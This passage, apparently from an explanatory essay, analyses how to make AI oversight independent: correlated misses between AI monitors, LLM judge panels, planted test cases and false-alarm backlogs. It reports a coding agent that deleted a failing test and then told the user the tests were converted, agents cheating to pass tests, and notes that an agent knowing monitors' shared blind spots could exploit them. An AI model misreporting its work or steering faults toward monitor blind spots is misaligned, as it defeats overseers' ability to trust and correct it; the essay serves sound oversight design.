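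Counting copies of one report as separate evidence exaggerates how much the manager knows. If each report were four times as likely for a sound release as for a faulty one, three independent reports would turn even odds into 64 to 1, a 98% probability that the release is sound. Three copies of one report justify odds of only 4 to 1, or 80%.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes a coding agent that was updating a set of software tests. The agent deleted one test that it had failed to convert, noted the removal in its reasoning, and then told the user in its summary that the tests had been converted. Anyone who wrote a progress report from that summary would have unknowingly repeated the error. Zhang found severe misrepresentation of success in about 2% of 8,600 real sessions.

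The usefulness of an agent's own account also depends on the model. In an experiment on whether coding agents break explicit instructions to pass tests, *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) found that Kimi K3 clearly explained the conflict in 84% of the episodes in which it cheated, and Gemini 3.6 Flash in none.

To count channels properly, an overseer has to trace each report back to whoever first recorded the facts. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) includes this in its definition of an auditable claim, which requires that before the check begins, the auditor fix the policy, the scope, the records and who wrote them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. In the payroll example, the agent would be the original writer of the status message, the dashboard and the email. The raw test output in a tamper-evident log would have a different original writer, the test software,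 provided that the agent can't control what the software records.

### A second AI monitor

Adding another AI monitor looks like an easy way to get an independent channel. How much it adds depends on whether it notices what the existing monitor misses. Suppose each monitor misses 20% of deliberately delayed reports, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses, from 0 for unrelated misses to 1 for identical ones. The probability that both miss the same report is

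0.2² + ρ × 0.2 × 0.8

| Correlation between misses | Both monitors miss the report | Share of the original monitor's misses that the new one catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% |
| 0.8 | 17% | 16% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% |

A less accurate second monitor can be the better choice if its errors are less correlated with those of the existing monitor. If the existing monitor misses 20% of delayed reports, adding one that independently misses 40% would reduce joint misses to 8%. Adding one that also misses 20%, but whose misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the existing monitor's, would reduce them only to 12%.

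Correlation also limits what large panels can add. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Guneet Kohli, 2026), cited in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), argues that correlated errors undermine panels of language models, and its title suggests the size of the loss. By the standard formula for averaging scores, *n* judges whose errors have correlation ρ are equivalent to *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ] independent judges, so nine are equivalent to two when ρ is about 0.44.

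Developers have practical reasons to use monitors that are similar to the agents they oversee. monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, report that AI monitors are now the main oversight of agents inside AI companies, and that companies often build these monitors from their own internal models. A monitor that shares its training with the agent may accept the same poor excuse for a delay that the agent would.

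Outside investigators face a similar difficulty. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. The agents had left about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), so METR's small team used AI to read them. The team spent roughly $400,000 on this and still wasn't sure the AI's account was accurate. Repeating the analysis with another model would reduce that uncertainty only to the extent that the models made different mistakes.

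An overseer can estimate the correlation between two monitors' misses by planting known faults and late reports in their work. If each monitor misses 20 of 100 planted cases and both miss the same 12, the correlation is 0.5. Measuring how often the monitors agree overall is a poor substitute, because two good monitors will agree on most easy cases whether or not their mistakes are related. Planted cases may also overstate how well the pair works, since an agent that knew what both monitors tended to miss could choose cases of that kind.

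Adding a different monitor also adds false alarms. If each monitor wrongly flags 5% of 1,000 honest reports a day, one monitor produces 50 false alarms and two independent monitors produce about 98. Jin, Sokol and Wagman (2026), in *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring*, find that when people have little time to review what an AI flags, the rate of false positives matters as much as the rate of detection. Partial investment in AI monitoring can then create a backlog instead of deterring violations. Requiring both monitors to agree before raising an alarm would reduce the backlog, but it would also miss every case that only one of them caught.

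Two different models can make the same mistake if they read the same text. Brodsky (2026), in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when an AI's reasoning is the main clue that something is wrong. If both monitors see only the agent's summary and reasoning, they can't detect a fault that those texts don't reveal. Giving one monitor the raw test results, and withholding the agent's explanation until that monitor has reached a verdict, may therefore add more independence than switching to another company's model.
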